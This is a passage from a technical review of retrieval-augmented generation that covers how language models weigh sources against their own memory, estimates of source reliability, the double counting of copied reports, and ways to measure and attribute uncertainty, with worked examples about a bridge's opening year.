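Elasticity was close to zero for the clearly false claims in all four models, and higher for most of the other claims. Llama 3.3 70B was the most persuadable on average and GPT-4o the least. Some of this change in agreement is reasonable, since a model that strongly agrees with an absolute claim should agree less strongly when someone cites a large trial against it.

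The division makes the averages hard to interpret. A shift of two points counts as 2 if a Reddit user cites a pilot study, but as 0.125 if the World Health Organization cites a trial. A model that shifts equally for every source therefore gets its highest scores with the worst sources, so high elasticity may mean that the source makes no difference to the model's answer. On the claim about stretching before exercise, Llama shifted the full six points when the Reddit user cited the pilot study, so a better source could not have shifted it further.

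Qi and Lerman also compared persuasion with internal uncertainty in the two models whose token probabilities they could read. They computed the entropy of the seven possible ratings, scaled from 0 to 1, and derived two indicators: the gap between the model's stated confidence and its internal certainty (1 minus the entropy), and the change in entropy during the persuasion attempt. In Qwen3.5-9B, the size of the elasticity correlated with the confidence gap (r = 0.18) but not significantly with the entropy change. In Llama, it correlated with the entropy change (r = 0.19) but not with the gap. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and the entropy change is available only after the model has read the counter-claim, so neither indicator would give much warning that a source was about to mislead the model. They also can't show whether the model doubted its own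 view or the source.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Checking a source's claims by hand is slow, so some systems estimate reliability by comparing sources with one another. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built such a system, called RA-RAG. Before it answers any user, it estimates how reliable each source is:

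1. It divides the document collection by source. A source can be a news site, a single social media account or a politician.
2. It turns claims in the documents into questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?", and answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents. If the documents don't support an answer, a filter replaces it with "I don't know". Answers with the same meaning count as one.
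3. It gives every source a weight of 1 and treats the answer with the most total weight as provisionally true.
4. It scores each source by the share of its answers that match the provisional truth, leaving out "I don't know". This share, w, is the source's estimated reliability.
5. It converts w into a new voting weight and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle.

No step uses a list of correct answers. When a user asks a question, the system again gets one answer per source and chooses the answer u with the largest total weight:

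answer = the u that maximizes Σ vᵢ × 1[source i answers u]

Here vᵢ is the weight of source i, and the bracketed term is 1 if that source gave answer u and 0 if not. Suppose the bridge authority's archive has a weight of 0.9 and gives 1932, while two travel blogs, each with a weight of 0.4, give 1936. Then 1936 wins a plain majority vote by two to one, but 1932 wins the weighted vote by 0.9 to 0.8.

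RA-RAG doesn't use the estimated reliability itself as the weight. With N sources, it uses

vᵢ = N × wᵢ − 1

If the estimated reliabilities are 0.9 for one source and 0.4 for each of the two blogs, the weights become 1.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and 1932 wins by 1.7 to 0.4. N is the largest possible number of different answers. A source that picked at random among N answers would be right 1/N of the time, and the formula gives it a weight of zero. The correction matters less as N grows. With 1,000 sources, the same reliabilities give weights of 899 and 399, and the two blogs together come nearly as close to winning as they did with weights of 0.9 and 0.4. Hwang and colleagues note that N can be capped when there are many sources.

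The researchers tested RA-RAG on simulated sources, each with its own probability of giving true information. They used 200 questions per dataset to estimate the sources' reliability and another 1,400 to test the answers. RA-RAG did better than majority voting and ordinary RAG, and nearly as well as a vote that used the true reliabilities. In one test, some of the nine sources were right 90% of the time and the rest 10%. Majority voting's accuracy fell sharply once more than four sources were unreliable, but RA-RAG's did not. To save computation, RA-RAG can consult only the four most reliable sources that have relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this cut the text processed per question by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

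Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and a social media account, using news search results to check their claims. The true values come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact for the politicians and from manual checks for the account.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Share of claims actually true |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 |
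| Breaking-news account on X | 0.660 | 0.738 |

The estimates rank the sources correctly and are fairly close, but the news results could have included PolitiFact's own verdicts, which would make the task easier than judging a new claim. Fact-checkers also choose which claims to examine, so the figures don't describe everything the two politicians said. Hwang and colleagues expect the method to have trouble with specialized topics that few other sources cover, and with a reliable source that suddenly becomes unreliable, for instance after someone hacks an account.

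Later systems address some of these limits. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates each source's reliability after every query, based on how its documents scored. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses search engine ranking as a stand-in for reliability and suggests citation counts or publication venue for academic search. *ReliableRAG* (2026) uses reliability to guide reasoning on questions whose answers combine several facts, and its tests include one planted low-credibility document per question.

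A single reliability score per source can still be too coarse, since a source may be right about one kind of fact and wrong about another. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) contrasts RA-RAG's single score with reliability that depends on the question. Good sources can also disagree. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* that transplant centers' patient handbooks answer the same questions differently, so a patient's answer depends on which handbook the system retrieves. A vote would hide that disagreement. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) instead answers directly when the evidence is consistent, explains the disagreement when it matters, and abstains when the evidence can't support an answer.

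### Fixed scores by type of source

A simpler approach is to assign reliability by type of source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gives peer-reviewed papers a score of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30. The method multiplies this score by the document's similarity to the question and ranks documents by the product. An AI-generated post with a similarity of 0.80 gets 0.24, so it ranks below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.50, which gets 0.475.

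They state that the scores are "not learned from data" and don't claim the scores are optimal. The scores rank sources in much the same order that Schuster and colleagues found in models, but neither study tests whether that order matches how often such sources are right.

In a test with 120 health documents and 10 questions, the share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The share of planted misleading documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and it rose for two questions. The planted documents were correctly labeled as user-generated or AI-generated, which is the easiest case for the method. A false document labeled as peer-reviewed gets the highest score. Removing the label from an AI-generated document also raises its score slightly, because documents of unknown origin get 0.35, more than AI-generated ones.

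A fixed score does have one advantage over RA-RAG's estimate, which is that a source can't raise it by agreeing with others.

### When agreement is not confirmation

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if they err independently. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* explains that each independent source adds its own increment to the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong). A verbatim copy of a source adds nothing. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites work from 1981 on the problem of dependent sources.

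Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for the cases in between. If k sources make normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, they are equivalent to k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never bring the total above two. Shao and colleagues also calculated exact values for yes-or-no questions when each report is right 65% of the time. The table covers three agreeing reports from one source, and its last column assumes that both answers were equally likely beforehand.

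| Correlation between reports being right | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% |

Copying does more damage to RA-RAG's method than this table suggests, because it also corrupts the reliability estimates. In an example with three sources and ten questions, an archive is right on all ten, one blog is wrong on four, and a second blog copies the first. The two blogs win every vote, so they match the provisional truth on all ten questions and each get an estimated reliability of 1.0. The archive matches it on six and gets 0.6. RA-RAG's formula then gives each blog a weight of 2.0 and the archive 0.8. The less reliable blogs therefore rank above the archive, and further rounds don't change the weights.

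Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many matching articles were outside the sample. Of 150 sampled pairs, 52 carried the same news-agency story and 40 came from papers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

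Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They showed four models either one report or three identical reports from different outlets, then asked whether claims about invented people were true. In another version, they added a note that the three reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of them.

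| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and ignored the note. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro was not statistically significant. With the note, that model rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims when given only one report. It apparently treated the note as a warning rather than a reason to count three reports as one. Famous names didn't make the claims more convincing. When the three copies came from Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4 accepted 55% of the claims, down from 90%, perhaps because identical text from three rival organizations looks suspicious.

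*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers discounted exact repetitions, giving them much less weight than the effect of a single message would predict. Models may not discount paraphrases in the same way. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models web documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial questions. Paraphrases of one document changed the answer more often than different documents did. For DeepSeek-R1-8B, for example, the rates were 76.5% and 67.6% of questions. When different documents did change an answer, however, it took fewer of them on average.

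A model may recognize that two documents share an origin and still treat them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, where one clinical trial often produces several publications. GPT-5.5 received the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, a second paper from the same trial, and a paper from a separate trial. It picked out the separate trial in all ten attempts. But when asked in a new conversation to weigh the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened for two other treatments. Repeated attempts used the same papers, so this is evidence from only three cases. An instruction to group papers by trial removed the error in two later cases.

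Telling a model to count each source once doesn't always improve its answers. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and compared the models' stated probabilities with the correct ones. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers got worse because they ignored useful reports. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were exact copies. How much less weight repeated reports should get depends on how closely they are related, which a user seldom knows.

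### Detecting dependence between sources

Near-copies are easy to find by comparing text. Metales and colleagues linked two articles if their sets of five-word sequences overlapped enough. This method caught 92% of reprints with light edits, such as a missing first line, but none of the 600 rewrites they made with three language models.

To catch rewrites, they compared names, numbers, dates and quotations instead, since a rewrite usually keeps these and an independent reporter usually adds new ones. The novelty of a later report is the share of such items that don't appear in the earlier one:

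novelty = items only in the later report / all items in the later report

A report with a novelty below 0.4 counts as a copy. This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 also invented details to make the article look independent. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognized only 17% of pairs in which human journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists tend to add their own material.

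The researchers then inserted claims into real articles and showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. Phi4 had accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims, but now accepted 9% for copies and 14% for rewrites. The two models tested also accepted fewer true claims, by 2.4 and 10 percentage points. This does not help against sources that agree on a lie and each write their own story, which Metales and colleagues describe as an open problem.

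Another approach looks at which answers sources share rather than at their text. Two sources that make the same unusual mistakes have probably copied, but finding mistakes requires knowing the truth. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, shows that this becomes circular when copiers are in the majority, because their answers then define the estimated truth and they seem to share no errors. Berti-Equille instead groups sources by known origin, or by how often they agree, right or wrong, and gives each group one vote, split among its members.

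Her sources were AI agents instead of documents, but the voting problem is the same. Thirteen agents answered multiple-choice exam questions, and six of them used the same weak model, Llama 3.2. Like RA-RAG, a standard method inferred reliability from agreement. It ranked these six as the most reliable and got 50.0% of the questions right, compared with 62.4% for a plain majority vote. Dividing the votes raised accuracy to 71.6%, and the reliability estimates then ranked the agents almost in their true order.

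The same correction does harm when the largest group is right. Berti-Equille repeated the test with many smaller sets of agents, chosen at random. Dividing the largest group's votes beat a majority vote in 98% of the sets where that group was weaker than the rest, but lost in 84% of the sets where it was the most accurate. Neither of the two statistics she tried could distinguish these situations without correct answers. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If all the agents use the same imperfect representation of a case, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one.

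Having a small number of known answers helps more than any of these corrections. On the exam questions, choosing the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers gave 80.5% accuracy, against 71.1% for dividing the votes. Twenty answers were enough to compare the agents because they had all answered the same questions. Web sources cover different subjects, so to compare them the same way, a system would need checked claims from each source on the subject in question.

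## How can the uncertainty of one answer be divided between sources and memory?

A single uncertainty score doesn't show whether a document confirmed a model's memory or overruled it. In the bridge example, the web page contradicts the model's memory, yet entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.61 nats. (Entropy comes out in nats when the formula uses the natural logarithm instead of log₂. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

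Suppose the system had instead found a page that gives 1932, matching the model's memory. The last column of the table shows invented probabilities for that case.

| | No document | Page that gives 1936 | Page that gives 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1932 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Probability of 1936 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Probability of any other year | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
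| Persuasion score (nats) | | 1.36 | 0.03 |
| Change in the probability of the page's year | | +0.70 | +0.10 |

Both pages leave the model with the same three probabilities in a different order, so the entropy, which ignores order, is the same for both. The last two rows differ between the pages because they compare the model's answer when it has the page with its answer when it doesn't.

### How far a document moves the answer

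Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, defined the persuasion score. It measures how much a context, meaning any text placed before the question, changes the probabilities of the possible answers:

persuasion = Σ p(a | context, question) × ln [ p(a | context, question) / p(a | question) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers a. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the page that gives 1936, it is

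0.15 ln(0.15/0.70) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.10) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.20) = −0.231 + 1.664 − 0.069 ≈ 1.36 nats

A score of zero means the context changed nothing. The score is only 0.03 for the page that gives 1932, although that page lowers entropy by the same amount.

Du and colleagues also defined a susceptibility score, which describes a question rather than a document. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts, and it equals the entropy of the model's average answer probabilities minus the average entropy after it reads one context. If the two pages in the table were the only contexts and equally likely, the average probabilities would be 0.475, 0.425 and 0.10, with an entropy of 0.948 nats. The entropy after reading either page is 0.613 nats, so the susceptibility is 0.335 nats.

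This equality holds only if the persuasion score also uses the average answer as its baseline, which would reduce the 1936 page's score to 0.30. The calculation above instead uses the closed-book answer, as *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes. That baseline is the useful one here because it is what the model would have answered from memory.

Du and colleagues computed both scores for six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 122 types of fact, each with 100 names, half real and half invented, and 600 short contexts. If susceptibility reflects the strength of memory, it should be lower for real names. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was significantly lower for 73 of the 122 types with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often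 in the training data, but the rank correlation was only −0.23.

A persuasion score has no direction. A page that moved the model from 1932 to some year the page never mentions could also score highly. Nguyen and colleagues therefore proposed a targeted persuasion score, which measures movement toward a chosen answer:

targeted persuasion = W(closed-book answer, target) − W(answer with context, target)

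W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where each unit of probability is weighted by how far it moves. In the simplest version, the target is a single answer and every other answer is at distance 1 from it. The score is then the change in the target's probability, which is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for 1936. Other versions set smaller distances between similar answers, so that on a scale of film ratings, 4 is closer to 5 than 2 is.

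Both studies approximate the answer by its first token. This makes the scores noisy when two answers share a first token, as 1932 and 1936 do if the model splits numbers after three digits. The targeted score also needs a finite list of possible answers, which free-form text doesn't provide.

None of these scores measures whether the movement was justified. In Du and colleagues' tests, adding the word "Definitely" to a context made it more persuasive for most yes-or-no questions, although the word adds no evidence. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 models nine positive reviews of a film and one negative one. The negative review had more influence in first or last place than in the middle, but this effect didn't appear in the models' most likely ratings.

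A copied mistake and the bridge authority's records could therefore get the same persuasion score. A score near zero is also ambiguous, because the document may agree with the model's memory or the model may not have used the document.

### Estimating whether a claim is true

To judge whether a model was right to follow a document, a system needs some estimate of truth. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a method called FRANQ, which scores each claim in an answer separately. Every claim is either faithful, meaning that the retrieved passages support it, or unfaithful, so the probability that it is true is the probability that it is faithful and true plus the probability that it is unfaithful and true. Writing each of these as a product gives

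P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true given faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true given unfaithful)

The formula itself is ordinary probability theory and holds for any claim. The method's accuracy depends on how it estimates the three quantities on the right (P(unfaithful) is 1 − P(faithful)). For claims in long answers, it works as follows:

1. AlignScore, a small language model trained to compare texts, rates how well the passages support the claim on a scale from 0 to 1. This is P(faithful).
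2. The answering model's probability for the words of the claim, with the passages in the prompt, provides P(true given faithful). Even accurate passages don't guarantee a true claim, because the model can pick the wrong detail from them, such as the year the toll road opened.
3. The system removes the passages and computes the model's probability for the same words again. This closed-book probability provides P(true given unfaithful). The model doesn't have to write a new answer.

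For short answers, FRANQ uses semantic entropy in step 2 and, in step 3, another measure of how much sampled answers differ. Fadeeva and colleagues apply both to answers the model gives with the passages in the prompt, so the memory term in this version no longer tests memory alone.

The raw values in steps 2 and 3 cannot be used as probabilities of truth. For example, if a claim has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its total probability is only 0.11, however likely it is to be true. FRANQ corrects this with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to claims that people or another model have labeled true or false. The function turns each raw score into the share of true claims among those with similar scores. The main version of FRANQ fits one function to supported claims and another to unsupported ones.

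The next table works through two claims from an imagined answer about the bridge. The first claim uses the example's probabilities as if they were already calibrated, and the other inputs are invented. The web page gives the opening year but doesn't mention a designer.

| Claim | P(faithful) | P(true given faithful) | P(true given unfaithful) | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1936 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.765 |
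| A local engineer designed it | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.430 |

For the opening year, the calculation is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.10. For the designer, it is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.40.

FRANQ reports only the total, but we can use the same terms to divide the doubt. The first claim has a 0.235 probability of being false. Of this, 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.190 comes from the case where the page supports the claim, and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 from the case where it doesn't. For the designer, the corresponding probabilities are 0.03 and 0.54, so nearly all the doubt comes from the unsupported case.

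The 0.190 comes from the model's own probability for 1936 after reading the page, which mostly reflects how clearly the page gives that year. It doesn't measure source doubt, because the formula has no separate term for the chance that the page is wrong. The model's memory strongly favors 1932, but the formula gives that evidence a weight of only 0.05.

### How well the formula works

Fadeeva and colleagues tested long answers on 76 questions, with three Wikipedia passages per question. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, a version of GPT-4o with web search labeled them, and people rechecked every claim it had not labeled true. The prompt told the models to take half their details from the passages and half from their own knowledge. Between 54% and 65% of the claims were unsupported, probably a larger share than in ordinary use. For short answers, the researchers used 1,000 test questions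 from each of four sets, including TriviaQA and PopQA, with five passages per question.

The table compares the main version of FRANQ with the best competing method for each model, using the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). PR-AUC summarizes how well a score finds false claims without flagging true ones. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of false claims, which is roughly 0.06 for the long answers. The Gemma model had 4 billion parameters in the test of long answers and 12 billion in the test of short ones.

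| Model | Long answers: FRANQ | Long answers: best competitor | Short answers: FRANQ | Short answers: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.140 | 0.124 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.173 | 0.162 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
| Llama 8B | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.647 | 0.640 |
| Gemma | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.496 | 0.474 |

The margins are small, and on long answers a competing method did better for two of the four models. Another version of FRANQ, which fits its calibration functions to all claims together, scored 0.150 for Gemma on long answers but only 0.043 for Llama 8B. These differences are based on little data, because the test sets for Llama 8B and Gemma contained 500 claims each, of which only about 25 to 30 were false.

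Calibration is the clearer gain. On long answers from Llama 3B, the expected calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.03 after calibration. But more than 90% of the claims were true, so giving every claim the same high score could also have produced a low error.

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested how well closed-book probability measures memory doubt. On unsupported claims in long answers, it had the highest AUROC of the measures they compared, at 0.667 against 0.585 for the next best. On poorly supported short answers, its AUROC was only 0.602, compared with 0.807 for the measure FRANQ uses there. The closed-book probability of an exact sentence depends partly on its wording, so it can be low even when the model remembers the fact.

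### When the passages are false

Fadeeva and colleagues also tested FRANQ with false passages. GPT-4o rewrote half of the retrieved passages to include plausible mistakes, such as a different date or place, and Llama 3B answered the short questions from them. In another version, they replaced half of the retrieved passages with unrelated ones.

Closed-book probability was the worst of ten individual measures at finding wrong answers in the version with unrelated passages, with a PR-AUC of 0.502, but the best in the version with false passages, at 0.801. Semantic entropy did better than it on a second performance metric with false passages. AlignScore was the worst of the ten with false passages, because a claim copied from a false passage is strongly supported by that passage.

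The researchers therefore found that closed-book probability was the best estimate of P(true given faithful) in this setting, which uses the model's memory to check the document. In the bridge example, replacing 0.80 with the closed-book 0.10 reduces the probability that the bridge opened in 1936 from 0.765 to 0.10.

With this change, FRANQ reached 0.813, only slightly better than closed-book probability alone. The researchers also knew that half the passages were false when they chose the measure, and in deployment that share is usually unknown. If the web page is right and the model's memory is wrong, the same change makes the system reject a true claim. Memory can be used to check a document only where the memory is more reliable, and FRANQ doesn't separately estimate when it is.

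### Support used as a sign of origin

FRANQ assumes that a claim comes from the documents if they support it and from the model's memory if they don't. This assumption is weak because a document can support a claim without influencing it, or influence it without supporting it.

One of the researchers' examples shows the problem. According to a retrieved passage, most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. The model generated the claim that the best time to harvest is during the "10–30 day ripening window". AlignScore gave this claim 0.61, because the passage contains no recommendation about when to harvest. FRANQ would therefore give a weight of 0.39 to the model's memory, even though the model almost certainly took the figure from the passage and added an inference.

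When this assumption fails, the formula can still predict errors because its scores are calibrated on labeled claims, but its two parts no longer show where the doubt comes from. The removal test would measure influence more directly than comparing texts would.

### Scoring two answers separately

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, avoid guessing where a claim came from by producing two answers. Their system, SABER, makes the model answer once from memory and once from the document, then estimates how likely each answer is to be right. It follows these steps:

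1. It reads the model's internal activations when the prompt contains only the question. These may indicate whether the model knows the subject.
2. The model writes several lines of reasoning from memory and several based only on the document.
3. The model reviews each line of reasoning, and SABER averages its activations during the review, separately for memory and for the document.
4. Two small predictors use all this information to estimate the probability that the memory-based answer is right and the probability that the document-based answer is right.

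The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1. SABER gives the more probable answer if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise can abstain. For the bridge, SABER would give the page's answer, 1936, if the estimates were 0.3 for 1932 and 0.8 for 1936. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.2 would mean that neither the model's recollection nor the page is good enough. The persuasion score can't distinguish these two cases.

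Zhu and colleagues trained the predictors on records of which answers were right for about 69,000 combinations of question and document for each of four open models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B when SABER always had to answer. CR-DPO is a competing method that fine-tunes the language model, which SABER leaves unchanged.

| Question set | Memory only | With the document | CR-DPO | SABER |
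|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 31.2 | 57.0 | 47.9 | 58.4 |
| ConflictQA | 22.7 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| ConflictBank | 23.5 | 69.4 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 57.1 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
| Natural Questions | 41.3 | 46.7 | 61.2 | 52.1 |

SABER did better than either of its two sources of answers on every set. On ConflictBank, it was right on 97.0% of the questions where only the document-based answer was right, and on 88.1% of those where only the memory-based answer was right. On Natural Questions, where CR-DPO did much better, SABER's figures were 73.0% and 65.3%.

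SABER divides the uncertainty more directly than FRANQ does, but each of its estimates still mixes several causes. A low probability for the document-based answer may mean that the document is false or irrelevant, or that the model reasoned badly from it. Each predictor also uses information from both answers, so the estimate for memory depends partly on the document. The predictors may have learned signs of falsehood specific to these question sets, in which case SABER might do worse on documents from the open web.

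### Varying the search and the reasoning together

Some systems search several times while answering a question and base each new search on what they have already read. This makes the two kinds of doubt harder to separate, because a gap in the model's knowledge can lead to a bad query, and a bad page can cause an error in the next step of reasoning. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) measure the combined effect with a method called R2C in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*.

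R2C first lets the system answer normally and records each step. It then returns to the recorded steps ten times and each time makes one of three changes, chosen at random:

- It rewords a search query, which may bring up different documents.
- It makes the model treat the information found so far as unhelpful or misleading and write a new query.
- It makes the model check whether the documents support its final answer and whether that answer fits the question. If the check fails, the model starts a new line of reasoning.

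After each change, the system continues until it produces a new final answer. The confidence score is the share of new answers that match the original, so seven matches out of ten give 0.7.

Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five search systems and three question sets, using 500 questions from each set and Qwen 2.5 7B as the main model. R2C predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.820. The best competitor, which prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "true", reached 0.767, and semantic entropy reached 0.575. R2C also retrieved more varied evidence, averaging 25 different documents per question, compared with about 16 for two methods that only resampled the reasoning. With three new answers, it did about as well as those methods did with ten.

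A low score shows that an answer is fragile but not why. Soudani and colleagues state that they measure total uncertainty and don't try to separate its causes. The three changes don't separate them either, because the one that alters the query also changes what the model reads and therefore how it reasons, and the one that alters the reasoning leads to new queries. To separate the effects of the documents from those of the reasoning, a researcher would have to keep the documents fixed while resampling the reasoning, then keep the model's instructions and earlier reasoning fixed while replacing the documents.

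Like other measures based on agreement, R2C can't detect a mistake that every source repeats. The tests used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where irrelevant pages are probably a bigger problem than coordinated errors.

### What a set of possible answers measures

*URAG* compares uncertainty in different RAG systems by turning each task into a multiple-choice question. It uses conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The simpler of its two versions works as follows:

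1. On questions with known answers, it computes 1 minus the probability that the system gives to the right option.
2. It picks a cutoff that about 90% of these values don't exceed.
3. For a new question, it keeps every option whose value is within the cutoff.

If the new questions resemble the old ones, the set contains the right answer about 90% of the time. An uncertain system needs larger sets to reach that rate, so the average set size is the measure of uncertainty.

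*URAG* criticizes entropy because it stays the same when answers swap probabilities. But the size of the answer set can also stay the same when a source conflicts with the model's memory. If the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.12, the closed-book set for the bridge contains 1932 and "any other year". With the web page, it contains 1936 and 1932. Both sets have two members, although the leading answer has changed.

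The benchmark applies eight RAG methods to eight datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for the main comparison. More accurate methods generally produced smaller sets of answer options, with a correlation of −0.76. On scientific claims, the most basic method raised accuracy from 45% to 70% and reduced the average set from 2.59 options to 1.94. On health claims, it raised accuracy from 45% to 54%, but the average set barely changed, from 2.62 options to 2.65.

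Two further experiments try to isolate the effect of retrieval. In one, the researchers added ten random documents to the ten each method had retrieved. Accuracy and certainty fell for most methods on two of the three question sets, but hardly changed on the third, a set of programming questions, 88% of which the model could answer without documents. This fits the view that irrelevant text affects a model less when its memory of the answer is firm, though the three sets also differ in other ways.

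The other experiment split health questions into those the models had answered correctly from memory and those they had got wrong. On the questions they had got wrong, retrieval improved accuracy but didn't make the models more certain, since the size of the sets stayed about the same. This comparison shows how retrieval affects each group, but it requires an answer key, so it can't divide the uncertainty of a new answer.

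*URAG* also tested feeding confidence scores back into the prompt. Swapping the score of the model's top option with that of a less likely one made most methods less accurate and less certain, even though the documents had not changed. Showing a model how its uncertainty divides between sources and memory could therefore change the answer being assessed.

### Missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge

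All the methods so far measure uncertainty after the system has retrieved something or sampled several answers. In *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026) aim to identify the problem earlier, from the model's hidden states (its internal activations) as it reads the question. They distinguish missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge. For example, a model may have seen almost nothing about the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, but may have seen the names of many coaches from different years for Chelsea, a famous one.

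One proposal is to train two probes. The first would predict how often a fact appears in the model's training data, and a low count would indicate missing knowledge. The second would predict the entropy of the answers in that data. If a fact appeared 100 times, 50 with one name and 50 with another, the entropy would be the highest possible for two answers.

The system would search when knowledge is missing and use more computation for reasoning when knowledge conflicts. If both scores are low, it would answer directly. In the Chelsea example, more reasoning might help the model list the coaches it recalls and pick the most recent. But reasoning can't reveal an appointment made after the training data ended, so a search may still be better.

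Dey and colleagues have not yet tested these probes. Their preliminary experiment used either semantic entropy or another general measure of uncertainty to decide when Llama 2 7B should search. With semantic entropy, the system did 5.9% better than the model without retrieval and 3.3% better than a system that always searched. These results support searching selectively, but they don't show that a probe can distinguish missing knowledge from conflicting knowledge.

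Both of the proposed probes also concern memory. "Conflict" here means competing answers in the training data, before the system has retrieved any pages. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) applies a similar idea to retrieved documents. Its probe uses hidden states from one layer of the model to classify the retrieved evidence as sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. It did better than prompt-based methods across 16 models.

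A system could combine the two approaches and check both the model's memory and the retrieved evidence, but it could still miss the disagreement in the bridge example. The model's memory favors one year, so a probe for conflicting knowledge might find little conflict. A single web page that clearly gives another year provides enough evidence and doesn't contradict itself, so it could pass the other check. The system would also need to compare the page with the model's memory.

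## Can the origin of an answer be read from a model's internal activity?

We learn little from the removal test when a page and the model's memory agree. If the web page also gave 1932 for the bridge, the answer would be the same whether the model copied the year or recalled it. But if copying and recalling involve different computation inside the model, measuring that computation could distinguish them.

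### How a probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, about 30 in the smaller open models. After each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A probe takes such a list and estimates the probability of some property, here that the answer comes from memory. The simplest common probe is logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

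P(memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the hidden state, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Researchers train a probe for origin as follows:

1. They collect prompts for which they know whether the model's answer comes from memory or from the context.
2. They run the model on each prompt and record the hidden state at a chosen token, such as the first token of the answer.
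3. They adjust the weights until the probe's probabilities match the known origins as closely as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.
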